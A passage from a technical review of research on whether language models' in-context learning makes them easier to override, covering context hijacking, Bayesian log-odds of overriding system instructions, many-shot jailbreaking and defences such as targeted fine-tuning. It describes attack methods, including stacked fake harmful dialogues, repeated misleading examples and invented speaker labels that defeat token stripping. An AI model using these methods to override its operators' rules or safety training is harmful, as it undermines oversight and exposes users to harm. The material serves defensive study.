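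Part of this correlation comes from how the measure is defined. A model that scores below 70% on clean examples is counted as tolerating no flips, and this applies to every model in two of the five families. A model can also tolerate flips without learning much from the examples. Flipped labels did much less damage on a task about the sentiment of film reviews, because the models could already identify positive words and relied little on the examples.

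### True statements that mislead

An attack can work even when its examples are true. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, asked three sizes of GPT-2 to complete a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport, and all three answered "tennis". The researchers then put repeated copies of the true statement that Nadal is not good at basketball before the sentence. The 12-layer model switched to "basketball" after two copies, the 24-layer model after eight and the 36-layer model after eleven.

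In this theory, what the model learned in training competes with the examples in its prompt. Each task has a hidden vector w, which varies around a typical direction β stored in the model's weights. The model starts from β and takes one step of gradient descent on the examples in each of its L layers. The attacker repeats one correctly labeled example N times. Its input x is as close to the query as possible while still having the opposite label, so it pulls the model's prediction toward the wrong answer.

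Li and colleagues prove that the best step size is about 1/(nL), where n is now the number of examples per task in training. The error under attack is then at most

c₁ − c₂(1 − Nd/(nL))^L,

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where c₁ and c₂ are positive. A larger power means a lower error bound. If Nd/n = ½ and the hidden factors are 1, the power is 0.50 with one layer, 0.56 with two and 0.60 with ten, and it can never exceed 0.61. Training on contexts twice as long raises it to 0.75 with a single layer. So in this bound depth helps a little and soon stops helping, while longer training contexts help much more.

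However, longer training contexts make each step smaller, and the model takes the same small steps when the examples are honest. Given only a few honest examples, it stays close to β, just as it does under attack, so part of this robustness is slower learning. By contrast, deeper linear transformers in their experiments both learned better from clean examples and resisted hijacking better. Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth, but their attacker can write false examples, which are harder to resist.

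Repetition works because of another weakness of the linear estimator. The labels in this model contain no noise, so a second copy of an example adds no information, but gradient descent on squared error still gives each copy the weight of a new example. Eleven copies of a sentence about basketball would not mislead a learner that counted each distinct example once, although eleven different sentences might.

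### Attacks on the query

The clearest proofs that robustness involves a tradeoff come from a different setting, in which every example is clean and the attacker alters the query. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) reuse the strong and weak features of the classifier theorem in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*. But they put the strong feature in a different position in each training task, and the examples show which position it is.

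The best weights of a one-layer linear transformer can be solved for exactly. After ordinary training, the model's answer is the sign of the sum of the query's features. The examples affect only the size of the output, never its sign, so the model doesn't use them to choose an answer. After adversarial training, the model does learn from its context. It weights each feature according to the examples, and strong features count for much more.

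Suppose strong features have a typical size α, weak features have a typical size β (unrelated to the direction Li and colleagues call β), and the attacker can move every feature by about β. The ordinary model then fails once there are about α/β weak features for each strong one, while the adversarially trained model stays robust up to about (α/β)². For α = 160/255 and β = 8/255, which suit image data, these limits are 20 and 400.

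Against a stronger attacker, the best one-layer model has every weight at zero and gives the same output for every input. With very many weak features, this happens even when the attacker can move each feature only slightly. But answering with the sign of the largest feature would still be correct on the training tasks when the attacker can move each feature by up to half the size of the strong feature. The task therefore has a robust solution, and the model fails because it has only one linear layer.

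Kumano and colleagues also prove that the robust model has two disadvantages. When the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak ones are always right, the robust model makes mistakes that the ordinary model avoids, as in the classifier theorem. The robust model also needs more examples to reach the same clean accuracy, though this comparison overstates the ordinary model's advantage, which comes from barely using the examples. On pairs of handwritten digits, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 93% and raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 68% to 64% and robust accuracy rose from 21% to 34%.

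Kumano's later *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* removes the one-layer limit. Each class is now a cloud of normally distributed points, centred at μ or −μ, and each task applies a new random rotation to the clouds. Given enough layers, a linear transformer trained against attacks on T tasks, with n examples in each, comes within about 1/√T + 1/n of the lowest robust error any classifier could reach. With ordinary training, a gap from that lowest error remains however much data is used, except when the attacker cannot alter the inputs or the clouds have the same spread in every relevant direction.

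The proof also shows how robustness reduces accuracy on clean queries. Suppose the features vary independently, and feature i has mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ. The most accurate classifier on clean queries gives feature i the weight μᵢ/vᵢ, while the most robust one uses μᵢ/(vᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the attacker's reach. This is shrinkage again, and it most affects faint but very reliable features.

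Two features with means 2 and 0.4 and variances 1 and 0.04 are equally informative. The best weights for clean queries are 2 and 10, with an error of 0.23%, but an attacker who can move the query by a distance of 1.07 raises the error to 85%. The best weights against this attacker are 1 and 0.38, which give an error of 16% under attack and 1.6% on clean queries, about seven times the original clean error.

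This tradeoff remains even with unlimited training tasks and examples. It disappears if the two variances are equal, because then both rules weight the features in the same proportions. In tests on photographs with six-layer softmax transformers, adversarial training raised robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4% and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%.

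Another theorem shows that, to come within a fixed margin of the best possible error, a linear transformer needs one example for clean queries and on the order of √d for attacked ones, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features, attacked queries need roughly a hundred examples, up to a constant factor. The √d lower bound holds for linear transformers of any depth and with any weights, so better training can't reduce it. However, the theorem relies on the demanding assumption that the attacker can cancel nearly all of the distance between the class centres, so as d grows the clean task becomes trivially easy while the attacked one stays hard.

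### How close these proofs come

These proofs are the closest that robustness research comes to a tradeoff theorem, because they measure learning from context and resistance to attack in the same model, but none has everything such a theorem needs. The limit on the number of examples covers a whole class of models, but the attacker in that theorem never alters the context. The theorem also shows that robust learning takes more examples, not that a model that learns better is easier to mislead. The attacks by Anwar and colleagues do alter the context, and V rises with A for the one-layer formula. That result covers only linear estimators, and most of it does not carry over to the larger networks in the same paper.

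None of these theorems includes a system instruction. All examples have equal priority, and the input doesn't specify what the model should do if they are misleading. The closest equivalents to an instruction are Li and colleagues' stored direction and the prior in ridge regression. Both represent beliefs from training that should change given enough evidence, whereas an instruction such as "answer only in French" should hold no matter how many English examples follow it.

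The theorems also assume that clean examples demonstrate the right answer, so an attack has to corrupt some examples, repeat a misleading one or alter the query. But the twenty English pairs can all be accurate, varied and written in good faith. A model that took a perfect median of their language would correctly infer that the pattern is to answer in English, and would break the rule.

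## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A model whose context contains twenty English answers has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical method for this. Each hypothesis starts with a weight, called its prior. The prior is multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The new weight is called the posterior. Applied to a language model, this method puts the system instructions and the examples into a single equation, which shows when the examples override the instructions.

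Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out the best-known version of this account. They assume that every training document comes from a latent concept, a hidden variable that determines what kind of document it is. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and produces a word at each one. A model that predicts such text perfectly must infer the concept as it reads, and its prediction is an average over concepts:

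p(next word | prompt) = Σ p(next word | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

The last factor is the posterior. If the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was", most of the posterior probability goes to the biography concept, and "Polish" becomes the most likely next word.

Biographies don't go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". A prompt that does is improbable under every concept in the training text, so the standard theorems about posteriors don't apply. Each unnatural join between examples can provide misleading evidence, but only up to a fixed amount. Xie and colleagues instead require the words inside an example to provide more evidence than that for the right concept over every rival. Each rival's weight then shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and the model's top answer converges to the best possible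 one. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join. Even when some rival is too similar to rule out, the extra error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of an example.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated a synthetic dataset called GINC, with five concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Small networks trained on it learned from examples in their prompts, and did better with more examples and with longer ones. With the smallest vocabulary and 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 4-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy and a 16-layer one reached 85%. When the training text came from only one concept, or moved between words at random, the 4-layer transformer no longer learned from examples. This is good evidence that a mixture of concepts can produce in-context learning, though text generated by five random processes is very different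 from web text.

### The log-odds of an override

Let r be the concept in which the assistant follows its rule, and c the overriding concept, in which it does what the examples do. Write s for the system instructions and x₁, x₂ and so on for the examples. If the examples are independent once the concept is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of c = log [p(c)/p(r)] + log [p(s|c)/p(s|r)] + Σ log [p(xᵢ|c)/p(xᵢ|r)].

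The first term is the prior log-odds, and the second is the evidence from the system instructions. Both are fixed once the operator has finished writing, and both are finite if each concept has nonzero prior probability and gives the instructions nonzero probability. The third term is a sum that gains an entry with every example. If the examples favour c on average, this sum eventually exceeds any finite number, and c becomes the more likely concept when the total of the three terms passes zero.

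Suppose that English replies are initially ten times as likely as French ones, and that the instruction "answer only in French" is 10,000 times as likely to appear above French replies as above English ones. After the instruction, the odds of the English concept against the French one are 1 to 1,000. If each English pair is three times as likely under the English concept as under the French one, six pairs multiply those odds by 729, which leaves the French concept slightly more likely. A seventh pair raises the factor to 2,187, which makes the English concept more likely.

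The switch is abrupt. The probability of the overriding concept rises from 7% after four pairs to 42% after six and 95% after nine. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) study such sudden shifts using a general theory of mixtures. In their model of in-context learning, the number of examples needed to find the right concept doesn't grow with the length of the context.

If the odds start at 1 to 1,000,000, they pass even at the thirteenth pair. Making the prior a thousand times smaller therefore adds only six pairs to the number required, because each pair multiplies the odds.

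Both numbers depend on how evidence accumulates. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let it grow more slowly than the number of examples N, so that

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α),

where b combines the fixed terms, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is between 0 and 1. The balance tips at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). With α = ½ and γ = log 3, the seventh example becomes the 40th and the thirteenth becomes the 159th. The evidence still has no upper limit.

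The type of prior matters even more. Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, discuss prompts that give familiar labels new names, such as "foo" for "positive". Their prior works like a set of imaginary earlier observations. If 1 of these supports the new label and 999 support the old one, the new label starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and needs 999 real examples to become more likely than the old one. If the whole set counts as a single observation, divided in the same proportions, the starting probability is the same but one real example is enough. So the starting probability alone doesn't determine how well a model resists override.

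### Learning efficiency and the prior

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) adds a coefficient K, the learning efficiency, which multiplies the number of examples and therefore the third term of the log-odds equation. If K is halved, each English pair multiplies the odds by √3, or about 1.73, so the odds pass even at the thirteenth pair instead of the seventh. A prior a thousand times smaller would give the same protection.

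But K applies to everything the model learns from context. If a harmless task, such as answering in rhyme, starts at the same odds and its examples are also three times more likely under the right concept, halving K delays learning it just as much.

| Change to the model | Examples needed to override the rule | Examples needed to learn the harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| Learning efficiency halved | 13 | 13 |
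| Odds on the overriding concept cut to 1 in 1,000,000 | 13 | 7 |
| Prior of the overriding concept set to zero | never | 7 |

Among models that differ only in K, a faster learner is always easier to override. If A is higher when the harmless task needs fewer examples, and V is higher when the override needs fewer, then V ≥ g(A) for some increasing function g. This is a tradeoff theorem, but only for a very narrow class of models. It fails if the class also includes models with different priors, because the model in the third row of the table has the same A as the one in the first row but a lower V.

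Even for the narrow class, the single K is an assumption. Arora and colleagues fit one value to all the tasks they model together, which keeps the number of parameters small, but Bayes' rule doesn't require it. Exact Bayesian updating has K = 1 because it counts each example's likelihood ratio in full. If a model were exactly Bayesian, its developer couldn't lower K and could change only the priors and what each concept predicts.

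Some evidence suggests that developers can change one concept's prior on its own. Bigelow and colleagues use activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. In their theory, this adds the same constant to one concept's log-odds for every input, so it changes b but not γ. The equation closely fits the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. However, their experiments track only the persona that the vector targets. A full test would also measure how quickly the steered model learns unrelated tasks. Ordinary safety training may work similarly, since Arora and colleagues find that it lowers the prior of harmful behaviour but not how readily the model learns that behaviour from examples.

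### A prior of zero

If the overriding concept has a prior of exactly zero, its posterior stays zero whatever the evidence. Removing the concept and redistributing its weight among the others in proportion to their priors leaves the odds between them unchanged, so every other task takes as many examples as before. Such a model is therefore a counterexample to any tradeoff theorem that covers all Bayesian learners.

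The convergence theorem of Xie and colleagues doesn't conflict with this, because it assumes that the right concept appears in the training text and that the prior gives weight to the whole family.

A zero prior suits a rule that never changes, such as a ban on helping with weapons, but not "answer only in French", because other operators want English. For the French rule, the second term of the equation must be zero instead, which means that any concept that produces English replies must assign the instruction a probability of zero. A model is unlikely to learn this from ordinary text, where people often ignore instructions.

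The GINC experiments show a limited way to avoid the tradeoff. When Xie and colleagues prompted a trained transformer with examples of five concepts absent from its training text, it failed to learn them from any number of examples they tried. This failure is desirable if the missing concept is harmful. But the network also could not learn harmless new concepts, so it is a poor model of a general learner.

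Xie and colleagues suggest that a better learner might handle unseen concepts by learning form and content separately, along with general operations such as copying, and recombining them. This ability would undermine the zero prior, because a model with no concept of "English replies" could still copy the language of the twenty pairs. To prevent this, the copying concept would need an exception, such as "copy the pattern, but keep to the language that the system instructions set". The exception wouldn't hurt performance on permitted tasks, so a tradeoff still doesn't follow. But a general learner may be able to produce the same forbidden reply in many ways, and each would need its own exception.

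Training probably cannot produce an exact zero. Language models normally turn their final scores into probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a positive probability as long as the scores are finite. The usual training objective, log loss, also penalises zeros. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is infinite if that probability was zero.

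*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) examines a predictor that uses only the frequencies it has seen. In one test, it faced an infinite penalty in 75% of contexts with 16 examples, because some symbol had not appeared yet and so had zero probability. Mixing in a 1% share of uniform guessing removes every zero and adds at most 0.015 bits of loss per prediction. Training on varied text therefore favors keeping a little probability on almost anything.

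If a behaviour never appears in the training text, log loss doesn't penalise a model for giving it zero probability. Even then, a finite number of finite training steps normally brings the probability close to zero without reaching it, and training against a behaviour has the same limitation. A developer can set a word's probability to exactly zero by banning it from the output, but the model can still express the same concept in other words.

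A very small prior on the overriding concept protects a model much less than a prior of zero. If each example is three times as likely under the overriding concept, a model needs prior odds below about 1 in 10^4,771 to withstand 10,000 examples. When the prior is small but not zero, the important question is how long a prompt must be to override the original instruction.

A model can also resist without any zero, if it allows for the possibility that someone planted the examples. Suppose that under the rule-following concept there is a 1% chance that the context contains exactly the kind of text the overriding concept would produce, perhaps because a user pasted in English notes. Then

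p(examples | r) ≥ 0.01 × p(examples | c),

and the examples can never multiply the odds by more than 100. From a starting point of 1 to 1,000, the odds stay below 1 to 10 however many pairs the user adds. The third term of the log-odds equation then has an upper limit. Harmless tasks are unaffected, because they conflict with no rule and the model has no reason to discount their examples. The cost falls on cases where the context should win, such as an operator who forgot about customers learning English, since honest examples meet the same limit.

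This argument depends on the model treating the pairs as user-supplied. In Camassa and Shiller's experiments, the contrary answers appeared as the model's own, which makes them much harder to dismiss. A model can't reliably discount user-supplied answers if it can't identify who wrote its input.

### Whether real models are Bayesian

All of this assumes that language models update their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of the rule called the martingale property. When the order of the observations carries no information, imagining further observations does not change a Bayesian's forecast on average.

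A coin has landed heads twice and tails once. A Bayesian who started by treating every bias as equally likely gives the next toss a 3/5 chance of heads. If the Bayesian imagines that toss, the forecast for the one after it becomes 4/6 after heads and 3/6 after tails. The average forecast is still 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5. A model whose average forecast changes after an imagined toss is drawing information from its own guesses.

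Falck and colleagues had six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, continue sequences of random coin tosses or numbers. After 50 tosses, continuations of 25 more mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Continuations of 100 more drifted out of that range much more often. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Some models also became certain more slowly than a Bayesian would as data accumulated. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but note that their datasets were small and synthetic. The models are several generations old.

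The title of Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, states the opposite conclusion. They study models that learn to predict numbers from examples, where each prompt comes from one of several types of task. They split the expected error into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of a perfect Bayesian, and the posterior variance is the error that the perfect Bayesian would still make. This split of the error into two parts holds for any model with bounded outputs, Bayesian or not, so the important theorem is the bound on the gap. The bound shows that the gap shrinks as the model trains on more prompts with more examples in each.

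The proof of this bound covers only transformers with uniform attention, which give every example the same weight. The order of the examples can't affect such a network's output, so the design guarantees an invariance that real models lacked in tests by Falck and colleagues. Wakayama and Suzuki also trained a GPT-2-style network with ordinary attention, and it closely followed the exact Bayesian predictions on a mixture of two task types. This result is useful support only for networks trained on the same kind of task they are tested on. In another of their theorems, the gap can grow with the distance between training and test inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs far from anything in training.

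Their result about the perfect Bayesian needs no particular network, and it agrees with the log-odds equation. If the true task type has prior ρ, the error from not yet knowing the type is at most a constant times

[(1 − ρ)/ρ] × e^(−Dk/2) + (T − 1) × e^(−Ck),

where k is the number of examples, T is the number of task types, D is the least average evidence per example against any wrong type, and C is another positive constant. A smaller prior delays learning only logarithmically, and at ρ = 0 the bound places no limit on the error.

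Chlon and colleagues accept that the martingale tests rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but on coin tosses the models they measured are close to Bayesian on average. After 256 tosses, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than a perfect Bayesian's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 higher, once 1% uniform guessing had been mixed into the predictions. They also prove that averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same examples never increases the expected loss.

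A small average gap gives limited protection against someone who chooses the order of the examples. Chlon and colleagues prove an inequality under which an average gap of 0.020 bits still allows two orders of the same examples to differ by about 17 percentage points in a typical comparison. In GINC, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. An attacker who puts the examples in the most persuasive order may therefore need fewer of them than the log-odds equation predicts.

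Whether a model behaves like a Bayesian also depends on its training. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, report small transformers that match exact posteriors to within a thousandth of a bit on tasks designed to rule out memorisation. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested a large pretrained model, Gemma-2 9B, on inferring a traveller's preferences from earlier choices between three flights. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with an ideal Bayesian about as often as chance. It agreed 69% of the time after training on the traveller's true choices, and 84% after training on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations. When they altered the Bayesian-trained model's activations to insert a different prior about the traveller, its recommendations partly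 followed that prior. This supports the idea that one belief can be changed separately, at least after this kind of training.

Written reasoning makes a large difference too. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for explicit probabilities in games of 20 Questions and in a simulated science task about invented proteins. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact posterior when a formula existed, and used code to approximate it closely when none did. But deliberate calculation differs from the implicit inference that Xie and colleagues describe, so a model that can apply Bayes' rule when asked may not apply it to whether its operator still wants French.

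Some overrides don't fit the equation. Ordinary chat is about as likely under an English-only rule as without one, so it should leave the log-odds almost unchanged. Yet in Kariyappa and Suh's experiment, longer stretches of ordinary chat made Gemma-4-31B-IT break such a rule far more often. It isn't obvious that a smaller prior on the overriding concept would have helped.

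## What many-example experiments show about override and learning

The log-odds equation predicts that a model will follow the examples in its context if there are enough of them. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested this on the leading models of the time in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). They filled the context with invented dialogues in which an assistant answered harmful requests, then added one more harmful request at the end. The models had learned in training to refuse such requests, so the experiment tested whether examples could override a trained rule, not a system instruction.

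With eight examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to at most about 1% of requests. The rate rose to between 4% and 18% with 32 examples, depending on the type of request, and to between 39% and 73% with 205. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B also gave the undesirable answer nearly every time with more than about 128 examples.

### The power law

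Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-probability of a harmful reply, which is zero when the model is certain to give that reply and grows as the reply becomes less likely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law in the number of examples n:

negative log-probability = Cn^(−a) + B.

C sets how unlikely the reply is at the start, a sets how quickly examples change that, and B is a floor that remains however many examples are added. When B = 0, the law is a straight line on a log-log plot, with slope −a and a height set by C.

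With C = 16, a = ½ and B = 0, the reply has a probability of about one in nine million after one example. After 256 examples, its negative log-probability is 1, a probability of 37%. Reaching 37% takes 1,024 examples if training doubles C, and 65,536 if it halves a instead. If B is 5, the probability stays below 1% however long the prompt is. A defence that changes only C therefore causes a limited delay, though that may be enough for a model with a short context window.

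### Harmless tasks and larger models

Anil and colleagues also tested harmless learning. They gave the base model behind Claude 2.0, before its safety training, growing numbers of examples from six ordinary question-answering tests. The negative log-probability of the expected answers again fell as a power of n. They took this as some evidence that override and in-context learning share a mechanism. If the same circuits produce both, they wrote, preventing override without harming in-context learning "may prove challenging".

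This conjecture is probably the best-known statement of the suspected tradeoff. The two abilities follow similarly shaped curves in the models tested, but this does not show that one requires the other.

The shared form is also weaker evidence than it seems, because very simple mechanisms produce it. In a toy model that Anil and colleagues analyse, one attention head averages a noisy signal from each of n examples, and the rest of the network acts on the average. The variance of that average shrinks as 1/n, so the expected probability of the reply approaches its limit at the same rate, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Two separate circuits would produce matching curves if each averaged its evidence.

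The results on model size are mixed. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned to insult users from fewer examples and had a larger exponent a, which suggests that better learners are easier to override. But in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the exponent was the same at every size on two harmless tests, TruthfulQA and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Larger models did better on those tests at every prompt length, but they didn't improve faster with extra examples. That pattern didn't hold for the same family on the psychopathy questions. Larger models therefore perform better on both override and harmless tasks, but the speed of learning, which is what the conjecture is about, doesn't consistently increase with size.

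### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora and colleagues derived a different curve from Bayes' rule. The probability that the model gives to the next example after n examples of the same task is

[ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)].

P⁺ is the probability that the demonstrated concept assigns to one of its own examples, and P⁻ is the probability that rival concepts assign to that same example. The demonstrated and rival concepts have priors ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, and K is the learning efficiency. The formula is an average of P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by the concepts' posteriors.

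Suppose the demonstrated concept has a prior of 0.001, with P⁺ = 0.6, P⁻ = 0.2 and K = 1. The formula gives 0.20 with no examples, 0.37 after six, 0.47 after seven and almost 0.60 after twelve. The priors determine when the probability rises. K and the ratio of P⁺ to P⁻ determine how steep the rise is, and P⁺ is the ceiling.

Arora and colleagues first fitted the Bayesian law to small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset of Xie and colleagues. They fitted each formula to the first 5% of a learning curve and used it to predict the rest. The average error was 0.049 for the Bayesian law and 0.062 for the power law, as a share of the mean probability. When they fitted the formulas to whole curves, the Bayesian law had no advantage (0.028 against 0.027). GINC also favours the Bayesian law, because its data come from a small set of hidden concepts, as the law assumes. The fitted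 priors were roughly equal, as they should have been, and K was higher when each example was longer.

They then used the law to see what later training changes. They treated one of GINC's five concepts as wanted and the other four as unwanted. Supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on wanted text only, strongly reduced the priors of the unwanted concepts. A little fine-tuning hardly changed what the model had learned about each concept. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted.

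Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, instead lowered the probabilities that the model gave to examples of both the unwanted concepts and the wanted one. Here, suppressing bad behaviour did damage good behaviour. This is probably because the method rewards only the gap between the two outputs, so both can become less likely as long as the worse one falls further. This is a known fault of direct preference optimisation, and other training methods don't necessarily share it.

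Arora and colleagues tested a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after instruction training on reasoning, personality questions and harmful requests. According to the fitted law, instruction training lowered the priors of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples their posteriors still rose until they levelled off. The trained version was generally the better in-context learner, except on harmful requests. A simple tradeoff would predict the opposite, although this is only one pair of models and the untrained version also deteriorated in long contexts.

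The conclusion that training lowers the prior but not learnability depends on the law being correct. On seven instruction-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, four competing formulas had similar average errors, from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not significant. Three of the four formulas contain no prior. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning and don't claim to have proved it.

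### Evidence that accumulates slowly

In the Bayesian law, the fiftieth example counts as much as the first. Bigelow and colleagues instead have the evidence from N examples grow as N^(1−α), partly to match the power law. With α = ½, the 101st example adds only a twentieth as much evidence as the first.

They tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, such as a narcissist and a moral nihilist. The context contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions with in-character answers, presented as the model's own. They also steered the model toward or away from the persona. If steering changes only the prior, the effects of steering and of the examples should add in the log-odds.

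For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the theory's predicted probabilities and the measured ones had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The theory also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and in some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

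The correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it may sound, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted an equation with four adjustable numbers to average behaviour, and the strengths they left out of the fit came from the same personas and model as the rest. It is still good evidence that a developer can delay an override by changing one concept's prior, without changing how quickly evidence accumulates.

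A similar pattern appeared on a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news. So one equation describes both learning a harmless convention and adopting a harmful character. But b and γ have separate values for each task, and the equation doesn't relate the values for harmful tasks to those for harmless ones.

### Training against override

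A more direct test for a tradeoff is to train a model to resist and then check whether it still learns, and Anil and colleagues did part of this. Ordinary safety training, supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised C but left the exponent a about the same. The researchers then trained models to give harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to 30. Again, C rose and a didn't fall.

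After the supervised version of this training, examples of harmless answers no longer made harmless answers more likely. The model had already learned to give such answers without examples, so this result doesn't show that it lost the ability to learn from them. A fair test of that ability needs a task that the model can't do without examples.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, ran such a test. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were long runs of harmful or insulting answers followed by a proper reply. Others were ordinary conversations, and a few were number sequences to continue, included to preserve in-context learning. They then measured both override and in-context learning. To measure override, they used prompts with 48 bad examples (28 in one set) and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether each reply was appropriate.

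| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate replies, first set of harmful requests | 56% | 98% |
| Appropriate replies, second set | 71% | 99% |
| Appropriate replies, third set | 79% | 96% |
| Appropriate replies after examples of insults | 4% | 100% |
| Score for ordinary conversation, out of 10 | 7.85 | 7.73 |

In the test of harmless learning, the model saw strings of sixteen ones and zeros, each followed by the words "odd" or "even" in the matching order, with no instructions. It had to work out the rule from 1 to 64 examples. Its performance was essentially identical before and after the training. The small fall in the conversation score was not statistically significant, and the trained model also refused fewer harmless requests.

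The training had one visible drawback. In long, friendly conversations, judges preferred the untrained model's replies to the trained model's, by 52% to 23% in one test and 53% to 22% in another. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to style, because the trained model explained less and used fewer lists.

In the terms of the tradeoff inequality, A stayed the same while V fell from about 48% to 2%, averaged over the four sets. A tradeoff theorem could still hold for these measures, but the minimum override rate it implies at this level of A could be no more than about 2%. This is the best evidence so far that resistance to override can improve without reducing in-context learning.

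This result is still narrow. The only harmless learning task involved digits, and the training data included number sequences, so the test may have measured an ability that the training specifically protected. Learning a new language or classification scheme from a long prompt might have suffered more. The prompts were also limited to 8,192 tokens.

On three of the four sets, the training stopped harmful replies from becoming more likely as examples accumulated. On the first set they still became more likely, but more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that overrides would return there at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens, four times the limit they worked within.

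Ackerman and Panickssery credit the variety of their training prompts for the change in the exponent, which Anil and colleagues did not see. Half of the prompts marked the speakers with the model's own special tokens, and half used invented labels inside the user's message. Prompt length may also matter. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 65 bad examples and tested on prompts with at most 48, while Anil and colleagues tested prompts three times as long as those they trained on. If length is the explanation, the flat slopes might not continue much beyond the lengths used in training.

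### When learning defeats a defence

Another defence explains the invented labels. A company that hosts a model can remove from users' input the special tokens that mark who is speaking, so an attacker has to imitate them in ordinary text. On the untrained Llama model, this defence alone raised the rate of appropriate replies to at least 99% on all three sets of harmful requests, but to only 27% after examples of insults.

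Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this success came partly from the model's weakness, because a small model often can't work out what unfamiliar labels mean. Anil and colleagues had found that a larger model could. They replaced the speaker labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Within a few exchanges, the model's internal representations of those words came to resemble those of the usual labels, and harmful examples worked at least as well in changed formats as in the standard one.

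This is a case of in-context learning making a model easier to override, because a prompt can get around the defence by teaching the model a new dialogue format. But the link is specific to this defence. The fine-tuned model resisted both kinds of prompt, and the same judge rated at least 98% of its replies to insults as appropriate in each format.

Ackerman and Panickssery did run into a tradeoff with another method, which added vectors to the model's activations to help it tell its own words from a user's. Weak vectors didn't prevent overrides, and strong ones disrupted harmless in-context processing along with the harmful kind. If they had tried only this method, resisting override and learning in context would have seemed inseparable.

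### Short examples and safety prompts

Examples that show nothing harmful can also change how well a safety instruction works. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, using models with one to eight billion parameters. One safety prompt gave the model a role ("You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant") and the other gave it the task of answering safely. After each prompt they added three exchanges, either everyday questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals, followed by a harmful request in one of six attack formats.

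The examples raised the share of safe replies by up to 4.5 points with the role prompt but lowered it by up to 21.2 points with the task prompt. The largest drop was in Qwen-7B-Chat, whose safe replies fell from 96.5% to 75.3% when the examples were everyday questions, such as what the capital of France is.

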